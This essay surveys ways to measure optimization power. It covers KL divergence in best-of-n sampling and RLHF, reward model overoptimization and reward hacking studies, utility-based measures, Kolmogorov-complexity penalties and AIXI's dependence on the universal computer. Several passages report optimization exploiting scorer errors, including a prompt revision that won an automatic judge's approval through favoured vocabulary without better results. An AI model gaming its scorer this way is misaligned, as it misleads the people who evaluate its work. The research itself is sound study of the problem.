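Another proposal rates a whole system by the top fraction of baseline answers from which a random pick would do as well as the system on average. The best of 16 answers beats 16/17 of the baseline on average, and so does a random pick from the top 2/17. This gives log₂(17/2), or 3.09 bits, for the same selection. This assumes that an answer's value is its rank, and the figure would change if the best answers were far more valuable than the good ones.

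### Distance from the initial model

Researchers who study reward models mostly use the KL divergence, because the initial model provides a baseline and the formula gives the distance from it for any n. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used the KL divergence to study Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers, then optimized a language model against these smaller models and measured how the gold score changed.

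The gold score rose at first and later fell, although the small reward model's score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence in nats, the gain in the gold score from best-of-n sampling fitted

R = d (α − βd)

where α and β depend on the reward model and its training data. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and is back to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues settled on this formula using n up to 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

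Gao and colleagues also optimized the language model by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network itself to earn more reward. The curve then had a different form, R = d (α − β ln d), and the model moved much farther from the initial one for the same gain. They concluded that one shouldn't use KL divergence to compare the amount of optimization between methods. Some changes to a model increase the divergence without affecting either reward, while a small, well-chosen change can alter its behaviour a lot.

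For example, suppose someone trains a model to open every answer with a greeting that it previously used once in 1,000 answers, and nothing else changes. The KL divergence is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, nearly four times that of the best of 16. If greetings don't affect the score, the answers score no better than before and still average 1.44 bits by Yudkowsky's formula.

When Gao and colleagues measured optimization by the small reward model's score instead, the two methods looked much more alike. That measure also has a baseline, since they set the initial model's average score to zero. But it depends on the reward model's units and includes the reward model's errors.

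The KL divergence has remained the standard measure of optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on preferences, with no separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats the divergence as the distance optimization has covered, and says that penalizing it during training reduces over-optimization at a given distance. Gao and colleagues had found no measurable benefit of that kind, but warned that their result could depend on the training settings.

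### What a given distance buys

Khalaf and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in true reward while the scorer's reward and the KL divergence both keep rising. They prove that for best-of-n and similar methods, the average true reward either moves in one direction or reverses exactly once. The theorem therefore allows steady improvement, steady decline, a rise followed by a fall, or a fall followed by a rise, although their abstract calls the rise and later fall inevitable. The KL divergence increases in all four cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

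Best-of-n achieves its average rank with almost the smallest KL divergence possible, as Khalaf and colleagues note, citing earlier work. To beat 16/17 of the baseline's answers on average, any method needs a KL divergence of at least 1.833 nats from the baseline, and best-of-16 has 1.835. This bound concerns rank according to the scorer, so it doesn't apply to the answers' actual quality if the scorer ranks them wrongly.

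*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) constructs a case where the reward model scores the worse answer higher. The initial model gives answers a and b with just under half the probability each, and almost never gives a third answer. Moving almost all the probability to either a or b is a change of about one bit (ln 2 nats). People on average value a far more, but they disagree with one another and the training data rarely compare a with b directly, so the reward model scores b higher. Moving the probability to b is exponentially worse than moving it to a, even though both changes are the same distance from the baseline.

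The amount of training data also limits what distance can achieve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, consider answers whose true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A reward model learns from M comparisons between answers, and each answer has a probability p of being relevant to a new question. If the KL divergence is at most K nats, they prove that

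average gain ≤ σ √(2 × min {K, ln (1 + 2pM)})

For the best of 16 answers, the KL divergence K alone limits the improvement to 1.92 standard deviations, and a perfect scorer would achieve 1.77. Once K exceeds the logarithm of the number of comparisons, the limit stops rising, and further optimization may do harm by exploiting the scorer's errors. A developer therefore needs about twice as many comparisons to make use of each extra bit of KL divergence.

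Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and small reward models trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score achieved by varying n grew roughly with √(ln M), as predicted. The evidence that growth is slow is stronger than the evidence that it follows a square root. With the smallest reward model and noise-free labels, √(ln M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation and plain ln M 99.0 per cent. With noisy labels, plain ln M fitted slightly better. The square root fitted better for the larger reward models. They haven't yet tested the law with human preferences.

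Changes to a model's instructions are harder still to place on this scale, because counting the words changed in a prompt doesn't give the KL divergence of the answers. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, reports that revising one prompt raised the share of explanations that an automatic judge accepted from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. The revision had added vocabulary that the judge favoured, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not improve. Wahi's comparison of methods is theoretical and includes no new experiments on language models. Its main argument, which doesn't depend on such experiments, is that a small shift in the distribution can do more damage than a large one if the scorer's worst mistake lies close to the baseline.

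### From ranks to utilities

Neither measure accounts for how much better one answer is than another. In 2023, Matt MacDermott, who later worked on MEG, and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel looked for a measure that does. Their posts *Towards Measures of Optimisation* and *Optimisation Measures* compare the default distribution with an achieved distribution, which describes what happens with the optimization. For best-of-n sampling, the default distribution is that of a single answer, and the achieved distribution is that of the selected answer.

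They wanted a score that gives more credit for reaching the second best of three outcomes when that outcome is almost as good as the best than when it is barely better than the worst. This requires a utility function. The zero and unit of a utility function are arbitrary, so a sensible score must not change if someone adds a constant to every utility or multiplies every utility by the same positive number.

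Several attempts fail this test. John Wentworth, another researcher in the field, showed that maximizing expected utility is equivalent to minimizing the length, in bits, of a certain description of the world. But each unit of utility then counts as one bit, so doubling all the utilities doubles the difference in length between two actions. In 2012, Altair suggested dividing the rate at which expected utility rises by its current size. In a version for two distributions, raising expected utility from 3 to 6 scores 1. If we add 3 to every utility, the same change goes from 6 to 9 and scores 0.5.

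MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's own proposal measures each utility from the worst outcome. Write v(y) for the utility of outcome y minus the utility of the worst one. The score of an outcome x is then

−log₂ [sum of P(y) v(y) over outcomes y at least as good as x / sum of P(y) v(y) over all outcomes]

where P is the default probability. The fraction is the share of the default's expected utility, counted from the worst outcome, that comes from results at least this good.

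Changing the zero or the unit doesn't affect this score, but the score still doesn't achieve what they wanted. With three outcomes, the worst has v = 0, so the other two always make up the whole sum. The second best therefore scores 0 bits whether it is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst.

### The impossible outcome

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* rejects the proposal for another reason, arguing that adding a terrible outcome that never happens makes the scores arbitrarily low, because almost all of the default's utility then comes from avoiding that outcome. We can check this with utilities of 0, 4 and 8 and default probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The weighted sum is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3, of which the best outcome contributes 2, so it scores log₂ (3/2), or 0.58 bits. If we add an impossible outcome with a utility of −1,000, the values of v for the original outcomes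 become 1,000, 1,004 and 1,008. The sum is now 1,003, of which the best outcome contributes 252, so its score rises to 1.99 bits instead of falling.

| Utility of the outcome | Default probability | Original score | Score with the impossible outcome | Yudkowsky's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1/4 | 0.58 | 1.99 | 2 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.996 | 1 |
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This happens with any utilities. The outcomes in a target set are better than average, so their share of the weighted sum starts out at least as large as their probability. A terrible impossible outcome adds the same large amount to every v, which lowers the share towards the probability and raises the score towards Yudkowsky's. In the limit, the posts' measure equals his, which it was meant to improve on. The posts are right that the measure is too sensitive to an outcome that can't occur, but wrong about the direction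 of the effect.

### Six requirements

*Optimisation Measures* then turns the search around and lists what a good measure should do:

- It changes continuously with the two distributions and the utilities.
- Multiplying all utilities by a positive number makes no difference.
- Adding a constant to all utilities makes no difference.
- It is zero if the action leaves expected utility unchanged.
- An action with higher expected utility gets a higher score.
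- Choosing between two actions at random gives the corresponding average of their scores.

An informal seventh requirement is that the measure be interesting and not weird. Yudkowsky's formula meets only some of the other six. Suppose three outcomes with utilities 0, 3 and 4 are equally likely by default. An action that always gives the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. A fair gamble between the best and worst outcomes has a lower expected utility, 2, but a higher average score, 0.79 bits.

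Proposition 1 of the post states that the six formal requirements leave only expected utility on a new scale. By the requirement about random choices, an action's score must be an average of numbers attached to single outcomes. Since higher expected utility must mean a higher score, these averages have to rank all actions exactly as the average utilities do. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern shows that the numbers must then be the utilities themselves, multiplied by a positive constant and shifted. An action that changes nothing has to score zero, which fixes the shift. The result is

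score = c × (expected utility achieved − expected utility by default)

and only the unit, c, remains to be chosen. It can depend on the default distribution and the utilities.

The proposition needs one correction. It must exclude the case where every outcome has the same utility, because otherwise no measure meets all six requirements. Shrinking all the utilities towards zero only changes their unit, so the score must stay the same. But once they reach zero, all outcomes are equally good, and the score has to jump to zero.

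The score's behavior depends on the unit. If the unit is the gap between the best and worst outcomes, the best outcome in the example with utilities 0, 4 and 8 scores (8 − 3)/8, or 0.63. Adding the impossible outcome increases the gap to 1,008 and cuts the score to 0.005, which is the collapse the posts describe. If the unit is the standard deviation of utility under the default distribution, the best outcome scores 1.51 and impossible outcomes have no effect. But this unit is zero when the default result is certain. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel acknowledge that a clever choice of unit might still give something interesting, and regard the proposition as moderately strong evidence that none will.

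A commenter questioned the requirements. A person who wants money could take a menial job or rob someone at gunpoint and get away with it. Under the requirements, the job must score higher if it pays more, even though the robbery is harder to pull off. The reply was that a measure might reasonably credit only useful optimization, and that the quality of someone's result gives some idea of how many options they had. Altair doubts that optimization involves utilities at all. He thinks agents need utilities to choose between gambles, such as a 70 per cent chance of a good result and a 60 per cent chance of a slightly better one. Natural selection and gradient descent move things up an ordering without making such choices.

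### The least disturbance

If one of the requirements must be dropped, *Optimisation Measures* suggests dropping the one about random choices, following an idea from Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in agent foundations. His measure starts with the disturbance an action causes, which is how far it moves the default distribution, regardless of any goal. It then counts only the smallest disturbance that would have raised expected utility at least as much. The post measures disturbance by the KL divergence of the default from the new distribution, the direction that gave 17.6 bits for the best of 16.

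Suppose a model gives a good answer half the time, a short bad answer a quarter of the time and a long bad answer a quarter of the time. Nobody cares about length. Someone changes the model so that the probabilities become 75, 24 and 1 per cent. The disturbance is 0.88 bits, but most of that comes from replacing long bad answers with short ones. Probabilities of 75, 12.5 and 12.5 per cent would have been just as useful with a disturbance of 0.21 bits, so only 0.21 bits count. None of the greeting's 10 bits of KL divergence count, since the greeting makes no answer better.

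If an answer's utility is the fraction of baseline answers it beats, the measure gives 2.64 bits for the best of 16 answers, instead of 17.6 bits. A distribution with the same average rank can stay much closer to the default by keeping a small probability of each bad answer.

A problem with taking the KL divergence in this direction is that the credit becomes infinite when a good answer is certain, because the default gives bad answers half the time and the new distribution never does. The credit is 0.21 bits when the chance of a good answer is 75 per cent and 2.33 bits when it is 99 per cent. With the divergence taken in the other direction, the credit for a certain good answer would be 1 bit, the same as by Yudkowsky's formula.

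When an action lowers expected utility, its score is minus the smallest disturbance that would bring the achieved distribution back up to the default's expected utility. Among actions that raise expected utility, a higher expected utility always means a higher score. *Optimisation Measures* claims that this is true of all actions, but it fails for those that lower expected utility. Suppose the possible utilities are 0, 1 and 10 and the default has an expected utility of 5. An action that always gives 1 scores −0.85 bits. Another gives 0 with probability 0.95 and 10 with probability 0.05, so its expected utility is only 0.5, yet it scores −0.71 bits. It needs a smaller disturbance because it already gives the best outcome some of the time.

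## A run of coin flips whose target is named afterwards

Best-of-n sampling uses a scorer chosen before anyone sees the answers. In *Draft: Detecting optimization*, Altair asks what happens if someone chooses the ordering after seeing the result. Any end state ranks first in some ordering, and under that ordering the target set contains only that state. An observer could therefore claim that any system was strongly optimizing for the state it happened to reach.

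Suppose a coin lands heads twenty times in a row. If the ordering favours heads, only one of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible runs is this good, so the result scores 20 bits. Another coin gives HTTHTHHHTTHTHTTTHHTH, which has no obvious pattern, but an ordering that puts this run first also gives it 20 bits. For a continuous quantity, a single exact state usually has a baseline probability of zero, so an ordering that puts that state first would give it infinitely many bits.

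### Twenty heads against a patternless run

Altair takes his answer from probability theory, which has the same puzzle. A fair coin gives twenty heads exactly as often as it gives the patternless run, yet only the heads make people suspect the coin. He explains this with Bayes' rule. Suppose one coin in 10,000 always lands heads and the rest are fair. After twenty heads, the odds that this is the unfair coin are

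(1/9,999) × (1 / 2⁻²⁰) ≈ 105 to 1

The odds pass even at the fourteenth head.

To explain the patternless run in the same way, we need a coin that can produce only that run, which would also make the result 2²⁰ times as likely as a fair coin does. But there are 2²⁰ different runs, and we had no reason to expect a coin rigged for this one. If one coin in 10,000 is rigged for some run, and every run is equally likely to be its target, the prior probability of a coin rigged for this run is 1/10,000 divided by 2²⁰. The flips multiply its odds by 2²⁰, which brings them back to about 1 in 10,000, so we suspect a rigged coin exactly as much as we did before the first flip.

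This reasoning sometimes gives the wrong answer, since a fair coin lands heads twenty times in a row about once in a million attempts. *Algorithmic Statistics and Kolmogorov's Structure Functions* argues that a method that infers a fair coin from an unbroken run of heads is at fault even when the coin really was fair.

For optimization, Altair compares the hypothesis that a system reached its final state by chance with the hypothesis that some mechanism brought it there. The observer needs some idea of what the system normally does. Altair thinks the paradox doesn't arise for anyone without such an idea, just as twenty heads wouldn't surprise someone who knew nothing about coins. Any mechanism that produces the result also does well in this comparison, whether or not it pursues a goal.

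### The chance of doing at least this well

Bayes' rule uses the probability of the result that occurred, whereas Yudkowsky's score uses the probability of doing at least as well. So, as a commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* objected, a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimizer being at work if every optimizer would achieve at least 100 bits. The commenter saw the same fallacy behind p-values, which measure how often chance would give a result at least as extreme as the one observed.

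Of the possible runs of twenty coin flips, 21 contain at least nineteen heads, so a run with nineteen heads and one tail scores 15.6 bits. But the single tail proves that this isn't the coin that always lands heads.

The score does equal a log-likelihood ratio for one kind of optimizer, which always reaches the target set T but is as random as the baseline within T. Each outcome in T is then 1/P(T) times as likely as it would be by chance, and the logarithm of this ratio is the score. With nineteen heads, the optimizer would be a coin that always gives at least nineteen heads and favours none of the 21 runs that qualify, and hardly anyone would have thought of such a coin beforehand.

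The commenter allowed that the score also works if an optimizer is equally likely to achieve any number of bits. If outcomes are continuous and optimizers are equally likely to score anything from 0 to 100 bits, a 10-bit result favours an optimizer by about 15 to 1, and each further bit doubles the odds. A 5-bit result counts slightly against an optimizer.

### Charging for the target

Yudkowsky himself asked how we know that a random-looking string of 30 flips isn't what some mind wanted. He answered with his requirement that mentioning a goal must shorten the description of events. We can turn this into a correction to the score by subtracting the length of the target's description:

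net bits = −log₂ P(T) − K(T)

Here K(T) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the target set, meaning the length of its shortest program. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (2025) explains this kind of penalty through the Bonferroni correction from statistics. If any of k equally improbable events would have impressed us, we should multiply the probability of the one that happened by k. There are about 2¹⁰⁰ events with a complexity of 100 bits or less, so an event of complexity 100 and probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ provides 900 bits of evidence after the correction. An event of complexity 1,000 and probability 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰ provides 1,000 bits, so it is more convincing even though its description is ten times as long.

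We can use a small language for describing targets to calculate the exact penalty for naming a target after the flips. We assume the number of flips is known. A description that starts with 0 lists one run flip by flip, and a description that starts with 1 gives a minimum number of heads in binary.

| Result | Target | Bits | Length of description | Net bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 heads in 20 flips | At least 20 heads | 20 | 6 | 14 |
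| The patternless run | That run | 20 | 21 | −1 |
| 15 heads in 20 flips | At least 15 heads | 5.6 | 6 | −0.4 |
| 1,500 heads in 2,000 flips | At least 1,500 heads | 382 | 12 | 370 |

The 2,000 flips may have no visible pattern apart from the surplus of heads, and listing them would take a long program, but most of their score remains. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that a string with high complexity isn't necessarily noise, because it may belong to a large class that is easy to describe.

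Naming a target in advance removes almost all of the deduction for describing it. If someone writes the patternless run on a piece of paper before the flips, a program with access to the paper only has to copy it, so the description is very short and nearly all of the 20 bits count. Repetition has a similar effect. If a device gives the same patternless string of 30 flips ten times, the results score 300 bits. Describing the string takes about 30 bits, which are subtracted only once, leaving about 270.

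The formula is slightly less strict than Yudkowsky's requirement because it penalizes only the target, not the claims that an optimizer exists and has a certain power.

It does fit Altair's Bayesian answer, which is to treat every program as a possible explanation and give shorter ones more weight. If an optimizer with target T has a prior probability of 2⁻ᴷ⁽ᵀ⁾ and is otherwise as random as the baseline, 14 net bits mean odds of about 2¹⁴, or 16,000 to 1, in favour of the optimizer over chance.

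Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher in agent foundations, makes a similar subtraction to measure goal-directedness. She takes the length of the shortest program that does at least as well as the system by some utility function, then subtracts the length of the utility function and a penalty for unusual assumptions about the environment. The system's score is the highest result over all choices of utility function and assumptions. If, for one choice, the shortest program takes 500 bits, the utility function takes 100 and the penalty is 50, the system scores at least 350. If the goal is to do whatever the system does, the utility function is about as long as the system's program, and the subtraction leaves nothing. With the goal and assumptions fixed, her measure is essentially Yudkowsky's, with programs as the outcomes and a baseline probability that halves with each extra bit of length.

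### How often chance earns a high net score

If no bits are deducted for specifying the target, every run of twenty flips scores 20 bits for some target. After the deduction, the probability that a random run has a net score of d bits or more for at least one target is at most 2⁻ᵈ.

The proof needs a language in which no complete description is the beginning of another, as in the small language above. In any such language, the sum of 2⁻ˡᵉⁿᵍᵗʰ over all descriptions is at most 1 (Kraft's inequality). A target gives d or more net bits only if its probability is at most 2⁻ᵈ × 2⁻ᴷ⁽ᵀ⁾. Adding up the probabilities of all such targets gives

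chance of a net score of at least d ≤ 2⁻ᵈ × Σ 2⁻ᴷ⁽ᵀ⁾ ≤ 2⁻ᵈ

The probability that the flips reach 10 net bits by chance is at most 1 in 1,024, however many targets an observer considers after seeing the result. The descriptions don't have to be the shortest possible, but the observer must choose the description language before the flips.

Biologists have used a bound of this kind. In *Discovering simple DNA sequences by the algorithmic significance method*, Milosavljević and Jurka (1993) proposed finding patterns in DNA by looking for concise ways to encode it. In *Discovering Dependencies via Algorithmic Mutual Information*, Milosavljevic (1995) extended the method to pairs of sequences. He divided a 4,000-letter stretch from a human gene into overlapping 200-letter windows and measured how much knowing one window shortened the description of another. He set the threshold at 31 bits, which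 should keep the chance of any false match below 1 per cent.

Three pairs passed, with 51, 37 and 32 bits. Two of them matched known copies of Alu, a sequence that occurs in many places in human DNA. The pair with 37 bits came from a region that repeats the letters TGATAGA. Milosavljevic had expected the method to ignore this region, because the repetition already makes each window easy to describe without the other. Closer inspection showed that the two windows also shared longer units. He warned that the 1 per cent was mostly heuristic, since the calculation ignored an unknown constant in his theorem.

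### The choice of computer

Constants like this arise because Kolmogorov complexity depends on the universal computer that runs the programs. Any universal computer can simulate any other using a translation program. An object's complexities on two computers therefore differ by at most the length of the longer translation program, whatever the object (the invariance theorem). If that program takes 500 bits, two observers' net scores for the same target can differ by up to 500 bits. This could cancel the 370 net bits for 1,500 heads in 2,000 flips. But a million flips with 75 per cent heads score about 189,000 bits, so a difference of 500 would hardly matter.

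With twenty flips, the choice of language can determine which run scores higher. Suppose we change the small language so that 0 by itself means the patternless run, and put a 1 in front of every old description. The patternless run now scores 19 net bits, and twenty heads scores only 13. Someone who can make this change after seeing the flips has regained the freedom that the charge was meant to remove, so the bound on chance results doesn't apply to them.

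Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, mention such a language, in which the string "0" encodes the favoured answer and every alternative has an extremely long encoding. They note that the constant can be arbitrarily large and that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much harm the choice of universal computer can do. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment a program can compute, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. The universal computer determines the weights. Leike and Hutter constructed one that assigns about half of the weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows a certain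 policy, but gives no reward ever again if the agent departs from it.

AIXI then follows the policy unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. It never departs from the policy, so it never discovers whether the threat is real. If the policy predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI does worse than random guessing. On another computer, every policy is equally good for as many steps as the designer likes.

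With these computers, almost any agent can get a high score for Legg–Hutter intelligence, which is the agent's expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with the same weights that AIXI uses. Leike and Hutter prove that, with the right computer, an agent that does nothing can come arbitrarily close to the highest score. Every policy meets a weaker standard, Pareto optimality, which requires only that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some.

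Requiring a short translation program doesn't prevent this. For AIXI to obey the threat whenever it expects more than a thousandth of the maximum reward, the rigged computer needs only about 10 extra bits to run a normal computer's programs. The translation in the other direction is longer because it has to include the policy. One could require short translations both ways, but Leike and Hutter point out that somebody must then choose the computer to translate from. They also describe Markus Müller's attempt to find a natural computer by weighting universal computers by how easily they simulate one another. It failed because no stable set of weights exists.

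This result is more damaging for measures of how good an agent is than for net bits. A sequence predictor receives the same data whatever it does, so a bad choice of computer adds at most a constant number of errors. AIXI's actions determine what it sees, so it may never correct a bad start. The choice of computer changes net bits by at most a constant, and Kosoy says the same of her measure. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still treats the threatening environment as a problem for AIXI and suggests more exploration as a remedy. That remedy isn't available to an observer who has only one finished run of flips.

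### Patterns nobody has found

No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every object, so in practice people use file compressors or look for short descriptions themselves. Any description they find gives an upper limit on the complexity and therefore a lower limit on the net bits, and finding a shorter description raises that lower limit.

Altair gives the example of coin flips that match the binary digits of pi. They look random, but anyone who notices the match will stop believing the coin is fair. If a program for pi takes 300 bits, a match over 20 flips scores zero and a match over 10,000 flips scores about 9,700 net bits. An ordinary file compressor would miss the pattern and give the flips a score of zero. A commenter asked whether this kind of non-randomness is relative to whoever does the compressing. Altair replied that Kolmogorov complexity is relative only to the choice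 of universal computer. That is true of the complexity itself, but people's estimates of it depend on what they know, as the passenger's predictions do.

### Simple states that nobody steered

The charge also changes what the score detects. Suppose a run x of n flips lies in a target set T. We can describe x by describing T and then giving the position of x in a list of its members, so

K(x) ≤ K(T) + log₂ |T|

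up to a constant, where |T| is the number of runs in T. If all runs are equally likely, −log₂ P(T) is n − log₂ |T|. Putting the two together gives

net bits ≤ n − K(x)

again up to a constant. The right-hand side doesn't mention a target. It measures how much simpler the run is than a typical run of the same length, and the target containing only x reaches this limit. An observer who tries every target is therefore really asking whether the state is simple.

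Crystals are simple too, though nobody arranges their atoms. Dingle (2022), in *Optima and Simplicity in Nature*, explains why such states are common. We can identify any state by describing the set of possible states, the ordering, and the state's rank. Natural laws often allow short descriptions of the first two, and the rank of the best state is 1. The arrangement of atoms with the lowest energy is therefore simple if a short formula gives the energy. Dingle and Hutter (2026), in *Simplicity and Complexity in Combinatorial Optimization*, argued that, under certain conditions, states at the extremes of an ordering are more likely to be simple.

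The worst state is also simple, because the last rank is easy to state. Twenty tails score as many net bits as twenty heads if the language treats the two sides alike. Armstrong and Mindermann found a related problem in inferring people's goals from their behaviour. Reversing both a person's goal and the way they pursue it leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged and makes the description only slightly longer. A coin that always lands heads could be a device that tries for heads and succeeds, or one that tries for tails and always fails. Preferring the simpler explanation hardly helps to choose between them.

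The charge can also hide real optimization. One of Dingle's examples of a complicated ordering is matching people to jobs using a table of how well each person suits each job. With 100 people and 100 jobs, the best match scores about 525 bits. To someone who has never seen the table, the match looks like a random shuffle. They can describe it only by listing it, which also takes about 525 bits, so its net score is close to zero. For someone who has the table, "the best match in this table" is a short description, so most of the 525 bits count.

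Altair partly answers this. An optimizer that is part of a system and stores its ordering inside itself must be smaller than the whole system, so the ordering has to be compressible. For example, if a simple controller with 1,000 bits of memory sets a million switches to one exact arrangement, describing the target takes little more than 1,000 bits, leaving about 999,000 net bits. The answer doesn't help with the jobs, because the table of 10,000 numbers is larger than the match it produces.

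### The ice cube

In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Altair used Kolmogorov complexity to answer the worry that ice seems to melt because we become less certain of its state. He argued that an ice cube has lower complexity than the same amount of liquid water, and that this is a fact about the world, not about anyone's beliefs about it. He suspected that a system is being objectively optimized whenever the complexity of its state falls, but he was still working through the mathematics.

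The choice of computer is a weak objection here. Daniel C cites an argument that it makes little difference for any realistic pair of computers, and the example of melting ice supports this. Melting adds about 3.8 bits of entropy per molecule, and the complexity of a typical state is close to the entropy, so 18 grams of water is about 2.3 trillion trillion bits more complex than the same mass of ice. Even if translating between the computers took a program of a trillion bits, the ice would still be simpler. But someone still has to divide the physical states into cells and assign a string to each, which involves the same kind of choice as Jaynes's variables do.

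Daniel C also argues that complexity has physical consequences. Maxwell's demon is an imaginary being that sorts gas molecules and has to keep a record of them. When its memory is full, it must stop unless the record has a pattern, in which case it can compress the record and use the freed memory to sort more molecules. An observer's beliefs about the memory don't change whether it can do this. This makes complexity objective in much the same way as the work from a Whifnium piston. However, the demon can use only the patterns it finds, and no general method finds them all.

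So Altair is right that the ice cube's simplicity is a fact about the world, but that simplicity doesn't show that anything steered the water. A pond that freezes in winter loses as much complexity per gram as water in a freezer. And someone who melts ice to make tea gets what they wanted, even though the water becomes more complex.

Altair suggests two other ways to detect an optimizer. One is to look inside for a stored criterion, sensors, and parts that act on what the sensors detect. A freezer, for example, has a temperature setting, a thermometer and a compressor. The other is to check whether the process still works in other surroundings. The freezer still makes ice in July, when the pond is liquid.
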